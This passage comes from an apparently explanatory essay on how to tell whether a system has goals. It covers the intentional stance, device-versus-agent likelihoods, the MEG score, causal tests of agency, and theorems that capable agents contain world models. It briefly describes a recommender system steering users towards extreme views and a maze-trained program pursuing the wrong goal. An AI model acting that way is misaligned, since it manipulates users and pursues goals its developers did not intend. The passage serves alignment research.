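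Dennett also imagines improving the thermostat step by step. It might learn to see people shivering, work out that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold, buy fuel from the cheapest dealer and check the windows for draughts. The goal of a warm room would then explain many behaviours that would otherwise seem unrelated. Dennett sees no particular step at which the thermostat would start to have real beliefs.

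The third example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its policy network picks moves directly from the board position and plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A trained program that no longer learns and only reacts can therefore be an excellent candidate for the intentional stance.

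But knowing the goal isn't enough to predict individual moves, because the observer also has to work out which moves are good. A beginner could confidently predict that the network will win without having any idea where it will play next. In such cases, Dennett claims only that the stance lets the observer rule out most of what the machine could do. A chess position usually allows a great many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit.

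### Devices against goal-seekers

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison between stances into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from what the system has received and done so far. An agent is a system that they describe by its utility function, and they predict that it will usually do whatever serves that function best. An observer doesn't know which device or which goal to consider, so each side of the comparison is a mixture, a weighted average over many candidates:

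- M_d = Σ w(d) × (probability of the behaviour if the system is device d)
- M_g = Σ w(u) × (probability of the behaviour if the system pursues goal u)

Here w(d) and w(u) are the weights given to each candidate in advance. If the observer starts out thinking that a device and an agent are equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. The devices react only to what is directly in front of them and to their own last move, which gives 24 possible situations. Each agent has one of the four balloons as its goal. It takes a best step towards that balloon with some fixed probability and a worse step otherwise. The mixture covers every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent.

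Suppose the triangle moves right ten times along a corridor, with one balloon at the far end and the other three behind the triangle. The device mixture starts with all four moves equally likely, so the first step has a probability of 1/4. Each step right makes another more probable, so the next probabilities are 2/5, 3/6 and so on, and the product of all ten is 1/286. The agent mixture gives a weight of 1/4 to the goal of reaching the balloon ahead. Under that goal, the steps have probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, because each correct move lowers the estimated chance of an error. Their product is 1/11, and multiplying by the weight of 1/4 gives 1/44. The other goals add almost nothing, so the odds are 286 to 44, or 6.5 to 1, in favour of an agent.

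Orseau and colleagues report their results as negative log likelihoods. This is the natural logarithm of the probability with its sign reversed, so a lower number means a better prediction. In the corridor example it would be 5.66 for the devices and 3.78 for the agents. Their runs included these:

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
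| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took a roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Changed goal midway, agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Changed goal midway, agents may not switch | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. Raising e to that power gives odds of about 940 to 1 that it is an agent. The triangle running in circles is just as clearly a device. Guessing at random among four moves for 25 steps would score 34.66, which is better than the score from assuming that this triangle wanted a balloon.

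In the run with a change of goal, the result depends on whether the observer allows agents to switch goals. The triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards another. If agents must keep a single goal, half of that path is a mistake, and the device description predicts the movement much better. If they can switch, the agent description does better, by an even larger margin. An observer who could assign a new goal at every step without penalty could explain any movement, so Orseau and colleagues give a switch at step t a probability of only 1/(t + 1).

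The method can favour one kind of description even when both predict worse than blind guessing. On the random run, blind guessing would score 138.63, which is better than either mixture. The calculation still gives odds of about 12 to 1 for a device, because it divides all the probability between only two kinds of description.

The weights cause a deeper difficulty. Orseau and colleagues suggest that a more general version could consider every computable device and give less weight to those that need longer programs. But one such program could contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device would add at most the length of the planner. However long an observer watched, the evidence for an agent could not exceed the limit set by that length. They suggest also penalising devices for the computing time they need. Agents would then have an unfair advantage, because their planning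 time isn't counted, and almost everything might look like an agent. To correct this, they propose counting the length of each goal twice. That may be reasonable, but it shows that the answer depends partly on choices made before anyone has observed the system.

### A score for a mouse and its cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour indicates a particular goal. Entropy measures randomness.

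The calculation starts with a utility function that the system might be maximising. Some policies serve this function well and others badly. For every average utility that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of predictions, from a hopeless seeker of the goal to a perfect one, that assume as little as possible about anything else. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the system and compare it with blind guessing:

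MEG = max over π* of E[ Σ ( ln π*(action) − ln(1/n) ) ],

where π* is one of the policies in the range, π*(action) is the probability it gives to what the system actually does, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the system's decisions.

In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the most random policy with that success rate turns towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on.

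- Average log probability under this policy: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- Average log probability under blind guessing: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- Score: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable. The average log probability of its actions is therefore 0, and its score is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

The score measures the average evidence per run that the mouse isn't moving at random. If the mouse finds the cheese in 16 of 20 runs, the evidence totals about 3.85, which means its behaviour is about 47 times as probable if it seeks cheese as it would be if it chose by coin toss.

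MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure has three properties:

- Changing the zero point of the utility function, or multiplying it by any number other than zero, leaves the score the same.
- The score is never negative. It is zero for a system that chooses uniformly at random, and it reaches its maximum when the system follows the only best policy or the only worst one.
- The score is zero for any utility function that the system's decisions can't affect.

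A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore also scores 0.69. Multiplying the utility function by −1 turns a desire for cheese into an aversion to it but leaves the score unchanged. The avoider is as predictable as the seeker once we know that it always does the worst thing for getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result because the score is meant to measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and always missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than always finding it. Anyone who wants to distinguish avoidance from pursuit can make the score negative whenever a system does worse than random.

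An observer may not know which goal to test. For example, they might suspect that a video recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in what direction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore test a class of utility functions and take the highest score. They also prove that if a system's decisions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. Evidence of a distant goal should therefore appear in nearer events, if the observer measures enough of them.

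The two methods give different results for the thermostat because they compare it with different alternatives. If a room is too cold half the time and the thermostat always switches the heater correctly, its MEG score is 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse's. MEG compares the thermostat only with random switching. Orseau and colleagues' method also compares it with a simple mechanical rule, which predicts its behaviour as well as a goal does. A high MEG score is therefore evidence against randomness but not against a simple mechanism.

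### Success by accident

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that MEG can't distinguish pursuit of a goal from behaviour that happens to be optimal for it. In one of their examples, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy does equally well there, so wandering at random is an optimal way to pursue cheese. They conclude that MEG would count every system as pursuing any outcome it can't affect.

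This isn't a good objection, because the mouse scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that zero is also the highest possible score here, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. It would be more accurate to call every behaviour equally undirected, since the supposed goal predicts behaviour no better than blind guessing. The same answer applies to their example of a mouse so near a black hole that it falls in whichever way it moves. All policies achieve the same utility, so the most random policy is blind guessing and the score is again zero.

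Accidents are a more serious problem when the system does affect the outcome. Suppose the cheese is always on the left, and a mouse with no sense of smell always turns left out of habit. It scores 0.69. If someone starts putting the cheese on either side at random, the same mouse finds it half the time and scores 0. The first score was misleading because the mouse had faced only one situation. Similarly, a stone that happens to block a pipe does exactly what something that wanted to block it would do.

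Orseau and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because its result is only as good as the mechanical explanations the observer thought to include. Suppose the thing that moved right along the corridor ten times was a puck sliding on ice. The calculation still gives odds of 6.5 to 1 that it is an agent. The device mixture includes the rule "keep going", but gives it no more prior weight than trillions of stranger rules. An observer who knew about ice would give that rule much more weight and reach the opposite conclusion.

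MEG partly accounts for how easy a goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which a program has to reach a goal while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. They calculated the best policy for each goal size and scored it. The score was 37.8 for a goal of one square, 16.8 for three squares and 18.9 for four. Many policies reach a large goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it.

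### Which goals the observer considers

CliffWorld also shows how a system can appear to have a different goal from the one it was built for. When MacDermott and colleagues used their algorithm to find the utility function that best explained each policy, the scores stayed between 32 and 36 for every size of goal. With a large goal, the best policy still heads for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares explains it better than the real reward, which covers every square in the goal region. An engineer who relied on the score might wrongly expect the program to ignore the other squares if something blocked the nearest ones.

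If the possible goals include ones about the system's own actions, any system without randomness gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. Shah's twitching robot is an example. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring only goals about other things, such as where the cheese ends up. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

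The opposite mistake is to leave out the variables that the system's goal depends on. If a mouse is looking for water and the observer records only cheese, the score may be close to zero. A low score therefore means that the observer found no evidence of a goal among the variables they chose, which may not include the relevant ones.

Even a correct guess about a goal can be too vague. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that goes for cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and whether it would be satisfied with legal ownership of the cheese. We could answer some of these questions by swapping the cheese for another piece or offering bread. But each experiment separates only a few possibilities, and the same behaviour usually fits many reward functions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the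 conditions for identifying a goal from behaviour in principle. The observer must see everything and be able to design new environments, and the system must maximise its utility perfectly, in new environments as well as old ones. Real animals and programs don't meet these conditions.

The observer also has to decide what the system believes. A mouse that always walks away from cheese may dislike cheese, or it may want some and be wrong about where it is. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, therefore treat goals and beliefs together. They describe a system by the environment it supposedly believes it is in and an event it supposedly tries to bring about, and they allow any description under which its behaviour is optimal. They prove that every system has at least one such description, though it may be trivial, since any behaviour is optimal for a system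 that believes it will succeed whatever it does. A system can also have several descriptions, which they regard as a strength because it reflects the observer's choice in applying the intentional stance. This is a problem for anyone trying to predict what an AI system will do next, because two descriptions that fit all its behaviour so far can lead to different predictions.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to measure goal-directedness without naming a goal. They ask whether a policy is more likely to have come from drawing a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it, or from drawing the policy itself at random. The more the first origin is favoured over the second, the more goal-directed the policy is. They trained programs to tell such policies apart in 10,000 small artificial environments. The most useful clue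 was whether a policy chose actions that left it where it was, which the goal-directed ones did less often. The result still depends on how one draws the reward functions, and Xu and Rivera propose another version that rewards only a few states, to favour policies that plan far ahead.

### Wanting something and being bad at getting it

A system may have a goal but be too incompetent for its behaviour to show it. Both methods allow for some incompetence. In one of Orseau and colleagues' runs, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. The odds were still nearly 100,000 to 1 in favour of the triangle being an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple reaction would have got the triangle there.

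But if a mouse badly wants cheese and has a blocked nose, it will find the cheese only half the time, and its MEG score will be zero. We couldn't tell it apart from a mouse that doesn't care about cheese, however long we watched it in this situation. We might learn more by seeing whether it keeps searching, or by clearing its nose.

A policy's MEG score depends on which mistakes it makes as well as how many. MacDermott and colleagues also tested a CliffWorld policy that made an error on 10 per cent of its steps. It scored only 2.4 for the reward it was built to pursue, but 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. This is probably because, under MEG, an agent pursuing a reward should make mistakes that lose a lot of it much less often than mistakes that lose a little. This policy made errors as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, so a reward that penalises falling off predicted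 its behaviour poorly.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates ability from effort by first measuring what a system can do. If the task is to build a tower from blocks, for example, a system that measures blocks badly won't build the best tower even if it uses its abilities fully. The paper therefore compares the system's result with the best it could have achieved with the abilities it has. The system scores 1 if it uses them fully and 0 if it does no better than random choice. This is a fairer test of an incompetent system, but it requires a task that can be broken down into separately measurable abilities.

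### Small grids

Most of this evidence comes from very small environments. Orseau and colleagues considered four goals on one kind of grid. CliffWorld has 40 squares, and Xu and Rivera's artificial environments had ten states each. Larger environments are harder because the observer has to work out how an agent pursuing each candidate goal would behave, which can take more computation than anyone has. MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, so it cannot be measured from recordings of a system's behaviour alone.

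Even in an environment as small as CliffWorld, the search failed to find the best utility function. When the goal was one square, the search reached an average score of 34.3, while the real reward scored 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search can miss the best function, so its result is only a lower bound.

Other agents make the calculation harder still. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether its rival has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing, and the rival may have anticipated this. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

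The experiments show that the formulas give sensible answers where people already agree, as with a triangle running in circles. This is a reasonable first check, but it gives much less reason to trust the formulas in disputed cases, where the observer can't list all the plausible goals and mechanisms in advance.

### What a good prediction leaves open

An objective that passes any of these tests is one that an observer attributes to the system. AlphaGo's policy network behaves as if it wanted to win, but it could do so because it represents winning internally and chooses moves that lead there, or because training left it with many separate habits that happen to win games. The intentional stance may predict its moves equally well in both cases.

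Dennett considered it beyond doubt that people's behaviour has a pattern we can describe in terms of beliefs and desires. He treated this as separate from the claim that the brain contains a matching pattern, with a distinct internal state for each belief. He thought some version of that second claim would probably turn out to be true, mainly because nobody had found another way for a finite brain to handle so many possible situations. But doubting the internal pattern is no reason to doubt the one in behaviour.

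The distinction matters for arguments about dangerous AI because those arguments concern situations that nobody has observed yet. Commenting on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an essay about Dennett for alignment researchers, Rohin Shah pointed out that a goal may predict everything an AI system has done so far, but the system has never been in a situation involving human extinction. We would still need a reason to believe a prediction, based on that goal, that the system will cause a catastrophe. Shah thinks the reason has to come from elsewhere, such as how the system works inside, what kinds of program its training tends to produce, or trends in how such systems behave.

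In reply, jbkjr suggested that the attributed goal should also have to predict behaviour in new kinds of situation, but agreed that knowing whether it will requires further assumptions about the system's internal workings. MacDermott and colleagues describe a similar limitation of their own measure, which can give very different scores to two policies that differ only in their first move if that move leads them to different parts of the world. They suggest that working out what a network has learned could identify its goals more reliably, though in 2024 they considered such methods too immature to replace the study of behaviour.

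## Agency judged by response to changed consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The definition relies on this hypothetical change because watching what a thing does isn't always enough to tell purpose from luck. For example, a stone that happens to block a pipe works as well as a plug that someone designed for it.

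They contrast the stone with a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If customers started to care more about price and the firm found out, it would probably change its price. If someone fitted a wider pipe, the stone would stay as it was and let water past. The firm is therefore an agent and the stone isn't.

Kenton and colleagues offer this test as an improvement on Orseau and colleagues' method, which compares devices with goal-seekers and considers only what a system actually does. They add that the earlier method is of little use when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because describing the choice in terms of a goal is hardly shorter than describing it directly.

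### Arrows from consequences to choices

A causal graph has a node for each quantity of interest and an arrow from each quantity to the ones it directly affects. An experimenter can test for an arrow from one node to another by changing the first, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the second responds. Such a change from outside is called an intervention, and it gives different information from observing a change that happens on its own. Seeing smoke is evidence of a fire, but, as Levine points out, producing smoke with a smoke machine needn't make a fire more likely.

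The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The causal graph has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

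If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by moving right when the cheese is there or by sliding left when the cheese is there:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds the other 30 per cent of the time.

The same graph would fit a mouse that always turned right out of habit. To tell the two mice apart, Kenton and colleagues pair each node with a second one, its mechanism, which determines how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is. The mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. Experimenters can then change the ice or the cheese and see whether the policy changes too.

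| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Right succeeds | Left succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that adapts goes left after either change alone. After both changes it goes right again, because the ice usually carries it the wrong way and the cheese is usually on the left. The mouse with a habit goes right every time, so it fails the test. For the mouse that adapts, the experimenters draw arrows from the ice and the cheese to the policy. These arrows point the opposite way from the ordinary ones, because the consequences of a choice affect how the mouse chooses.

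The mouse needs a chance to learn about each change. If someone secretly moves the cheese for a single run, even a very clever mouse will go the wrong way. One way to give it that chance is to repeat the set-up many times, leaving the change in place until the mouse's behaviour settles.

### Telling ends from means

The mouse's policy responds to the ice as well as the cheese, although the mouse presumably wants only the cheese. The experimenters can separate the two by cutting arrows in the graph. For example, if they feed the mouse equally often wherever it ends up, its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. Its policy then stops responding to the ice, which shows that position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no later effects in the graph to cut, so the policy's response to it marks it as the objective.

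Experimenters also have to check that a response happens because of its consequences. Suppose fat from the cheese makes the floor more slippery. The floor then responds to where the cheese is, just as the mouse does. But the floor would still respond if the mouse's position had no effect on what the mouse ate, so the procedure doesn't classify it as a decision-maker. The mouse, by contrast, would have no reason to adjust its policy to the cheese if experimenters carried it to a random square whatever it chose.

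Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure identifies every decision and objective correctly under five assumptions. These include that experimenters can change every mechanism in any way they like, and that agents choose perfectly after each change and break ties consistently. The proof therefore covers only ideal agents, and the procedure could mistake a real mouse that learns slowly for a non-agent, such as a stone.

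The procedure also assumes that each agent has an objective that it can directly affect and shares with nobody else. In an assistance game, a person and a machine have the same utility function, so the procedure wrongly treats them as one agent. It can also miss an agent that gets what it wants only by influencing someone else's policy, such as a teacher who gives out gold stars so that pupils will do their homework.

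The mechanism nodes can also reveal goal-directed influence that the ordinary graph doesn't show. A recommender system may push its users towards extreme views because such users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of each user, so that changing the real user's opinions would gain it nothing. But Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past users' clicks. If people began to react differently to recommended content, the model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By their test, the recommender is therefore influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

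### Whether to count the maker

The thermostat fails the test. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will still switch the machine on whenever the room is too cold, making the room colder. A trained program that no longer learns usually fails too, because it keeps the policy that suited its training environment even when its actions start to have different effects.

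Kenton and colleagues argue that the answer changes if we include the process that created the system. If the designers had known that the thermostat would control an air conditioner, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Similarly, training would have produced a different program in a different environment, so the training process passes even though the finished program doesn't. They concede that considering a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they think it is an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

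In a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe this as adaptation on different timescales. Someone who feels cold can put on a coat within a minute, but a species may need many generations to evolve thicker fur.

This view is partly right. A Go network's moves suit the rules of Go because training under different rules would have produced different moves. The same isn't true of the stone, unless a plumber chose it to fit the pipe. A developer who wants to predict how a new training environment will affect the next version of a program also has to study the training process.

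But counting the maker makes the test less useful for predicting what a finished program will do. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, training rewards a program for reaching doors, and every door is red. If the developers had rewarded reaching windows, the program would have learned to reach windows, and if they had painted the doors blue, it would have learned to reach blue doors. These experiments identify the reward as the objective of the training process, yet the finished program might still head for anything red. Changing the consequences of the finished program's actions without retraining it is a better way to predict what it will pursue in new situations, even if most programs then fail the test.

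### Adapting without retraining

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed after training ends, but as MacDermott and colleagues note, people can still teach it some things in the text they give it. Suppose a language model controls a building's temperature with two commands, "heat" and "cool", and someone tells it that a technician has swapped the cables, so that "heat" now cools the building. If the model starts using "cool" to warm the building, it has adapted to a change in consequences without any change to its weights.

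Whether this counts as a new policy depends on what the policy covers. If it is a rule for everything the model might ever read, the policy didn't change, because it already determined what the model would do after reading about the cables. *Discovering Agents* treats a similar case as adaptation. A program repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The first reward affects its second choice, so its choices respond to a change in the rewards even if nobody changes its code. By that standard, the language model adapts too. This seems the better standard, since a caretaker can also respond to news about the cables without needing a new brain.

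However, a system can easily pass this test for one particular change. Imagine a thermostat that, when first switched on, runs its output for a minute, stops it for a minute, and reverses its rule if the room was colder with the output running. This thermostat could cope with being connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, but not with someone moving its sensor to another room. So it is more useful to ask how many changes a system adapts to, and how well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively it adapts, and how wide a range of new environments and goals it can handle. A language model may do well on range, because people can describe almost any change to it in words, but it may lose what it has learned when the conversation ends.

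A system that isn't told what has changed has to work it out and remember it. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove this for situations that look identical but require different actions. Suppose a controller is in one of two buildings, both at 17 degrees, and the same command warms one and cools the other. If the controller does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory must usually differ between the two buildings by the time it chooses.

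The theorem also limits how similar the contents can be. Suppose the controller always faces this choice after two steps, and a reward loses 10 per cent of its value with each step of delay. The right command is better than the wrong one by 10, and the controller's total is at most 1 below the best possible. Its chance of choosing wrongly in either building is then at most 1 / (0.81 × 10), or about 12 per cent. If the two buildings are equally likely, someone who saw only the memory could therefore identify the building at least 87 per cent of the time.

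A language model's conversation transcript can serve as this memory, but the model has to use it. A model that ignored the earlier temperature readings would make the same choice in both buildings.

### What an agent must know to adapt

A system that could adapt to almost any change would need to know a great deal about how its world works. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this. "World model" has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, and here it means a causal graph with its associated probabilities.

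Their method recovers the model by finding the points at which an agent switches from one action to another. Suppose a doctor can prescribe antibiotics, which are worth 10 if the patient has an infection and nothing otherwise, or rest, which is worth 6 either way. An ideal doctor prescribes antibiotics when the chance of infection is above 60 per cent. Now imagine an experimenter who infects a random share of the patients and tells the doctor how large the share is. If the doctor switches to antibiotics when the share reaches 50 per cent, the natural infection rate r must satisfy

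0.5 + 0.5r = 0.6,

so r is 20 per cent. The observer has learned the infection rate from the doctor's choices alone. Repeating this with other interventions recovers the whole causal graph of everything that affects the doctor's utility, including things the doctor never sees.

A doctor who makes small mistakes reveals the rate less precisely. If the doctor's choices can be worse than the best by up to 0.5, the switch may come when the chance of infection is between 55 and 65 per cent. The same observation then puts r between 10 and 30 per cent. Halving the permitted loss narrows this range to between 15 and 25 per cent. Richens and Everitt prove that for small losses the error in the recovered model grows at most in proportion to the loss. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal policies after such changes.

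The theorem makes several demanding assumptions:

- The agent does well after interventions on every relevant variable, and knows which intervention has taken place.
- The observer knows the agent's utility function.
- The agent's decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that determine its utility. The prescription affects how well things turn out, for example, but not whether the patient had an infection.
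- The environment isn't one of the rare exceptions in which a variable has no effect on average utility, for instance because its effects cancel out exactly.

The theorem also requires the agent to adapt without retraining. A program that learns each new environment by trial and error needs no information about it in advance. So the theorem doesn't imply that a thermostat contains a world-model just because its designers would have built it differently for an air conditioner.

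### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with the same unknown probability each time. An observer gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways: raise its left arm and then have the door open at most six times in ten pushes, or raise its right arm and then have the door open more than six times. The arm it raises shows which result it treats as more likely. Suppose it picks "more than six", but picks "at most seven" when the observer changes the number to seven. If it always picks the more likely result, the door must open with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74.

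The general result uses three quantities. P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and n is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can achieve in sequence. The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one, so a δ of 0.9 means that it succeeds at least a tenth as often. The observer's estimate P̂ then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

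If P is 0.5, a perfect agent's choices reveal it to within 0.1 when n is 51. The choices of an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 reveal it just as precisely when n is 501. Even an agent that usually fails can reveal an accurate model because, over a long sequence, one of the two results becomes almost impossible. An agent that regularly picked that result would succeed less than a tenth as often as the best possible agent.

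The bound is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.01 and a perfect agent has n = 51, the error can be 0.02, twice the probability itself. A very capable agent can therefore have an inaccurate estimate of how likely a rare accident is.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole environment and never chooses at random. They also assume that the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes don't change over time. They prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results doesn't need a model of the environment. For example, to open a door on the next step, the agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

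They also tested the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle longer sequences.

A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), relaxes some of the assumptions. It extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The limit is there because the robot could toss a coin to decide which arm to raise and then do everything else perfectly. It would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible robot, and its choice would reveal nothing about the door.

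*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of goals, and also considers agents that can't see everything. When an agent can't see everything, its success needn't reveal how the world works, since different hidden processes can produce the same observations. The agent does need a memory that distinguishes between pasts that lead to different futures, but only for differences that affect success at its goals. If none of the robot's goals ever depend on the colour of the door, it doesn't have to know the colour.

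Richens and colleagues observe that adapting to changed environments takes more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Someone planning a picnic only has to know that a low barometer reading goes with rain. If a friend jams the needle, the planner also has to know that the barometer doesn't cause the weather.

### Where the model is

These theorems show that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world-model, but not that anything inside the agent looks like one. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorems' conditions, although no part of it would predict anything. Richens and colleagues state that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses the model, for example to plan. Real networks are far too small to hold such a table, so capable ones plausibly store something more compact, but the theorems don't establish this.

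The result still improves on the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite to show that anything good at controlling a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues explain that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which could be to do the same thing in every state.

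Their own method recovers the probabilities of the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. It can also underestimate what an agent knows, because an agent that has an excellent model of its environment but plans badly may fail too often for the method to work. In that case, researchers might learn more by looking inside the agent's network.

The theorems also assume that the observer assigns each goal and knows it when interpreting the agent's choice. Without further assumptions, behaviour alone can't reveal both the goal and the model, as we saw in the example of the mouse that walked away from cheese. A recoverable world-model is therefore evidence that the agent is competent, but not that it has an objective of its own. For example, a navigation system that can find the best route to any address must encode a good map, but it needn't prefer any address.

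## Where an agent ends, and whether agency depends on the observer

All the tests so far assume that someone has already drawn a boundary between the agent and its environment. The vacuum cleaner is the agent, the squares and the dirt are its environment, and only observations and actions cross the boundary. Real systems don't come with this boundary already drawn. A household robot's battery, its camera and the remote computer that runs its software could each count as part of the robot or part of its surroundings.

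### An agent inside its own world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and his mind is big enough to hold every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, is in Alexei's position. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, and this makes her an embedded agent:

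- She has no fixed channels that carry all her observations in and all her actions out.
- She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete and accurate model of it.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself.
- She consists of the same kind of parts as everything else, and these can change or work against each other.

If Emmy is too small to store even one fully accurate description of her world, her initial hypotheses don't include the true one, and many of the guarantees of Bayesian learning no longer hold.

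A world larger than Emmy may also contain copies of her, and then her best choice can depend on where she draws the boundary around herself. Suppose two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, and each can either take $1 for itself or give the other $3. If Emmy thinks of herself as one robot, she should take the dollar, because she ends up $1 richer that way whatever the other robot does. If she thinks of herself as the program, she is choosing for both robots and should give, because each then gets $3 instead of $1.

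Even an easy choice can go wrong for an agent that reasons about itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take $5 or $10, knows its own code, and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 brings more, and otherwise takes the $10. Given enough time, it takes the $5. The culprit is the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing":

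1. If this statement had a proof, the program would find it and take the $5.
2. The statement would then be true. Its first half is plainly right, and logic counts an "if" sentence as true when its condition is false, so its second half is right too.
3. The program can prove all this. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true can also prove the statement itself.
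4. So the program finds a proof of the statement and takes the $5.

People manage to take the $10, but Demski and Garrabrant know of no general theory that explains how. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have since formalized AIXI's failures as an embedded agent, focusing on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

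### Optimisation without a separate agent

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) avoids having to say where the agent ends by studying the agent and its surroundings as one system. An optimising system tends to move from any of a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint's example is a sealed chamber containing a team of builders, food, materials and a plan for a house. If someone removes a wall during the night, the builders replace it in the morning, and the chamber still ends up containing the house. Water in a capped bottle is not an optimising system, because it only stays where it is, and if a molecule got out, nothing would bring it back.

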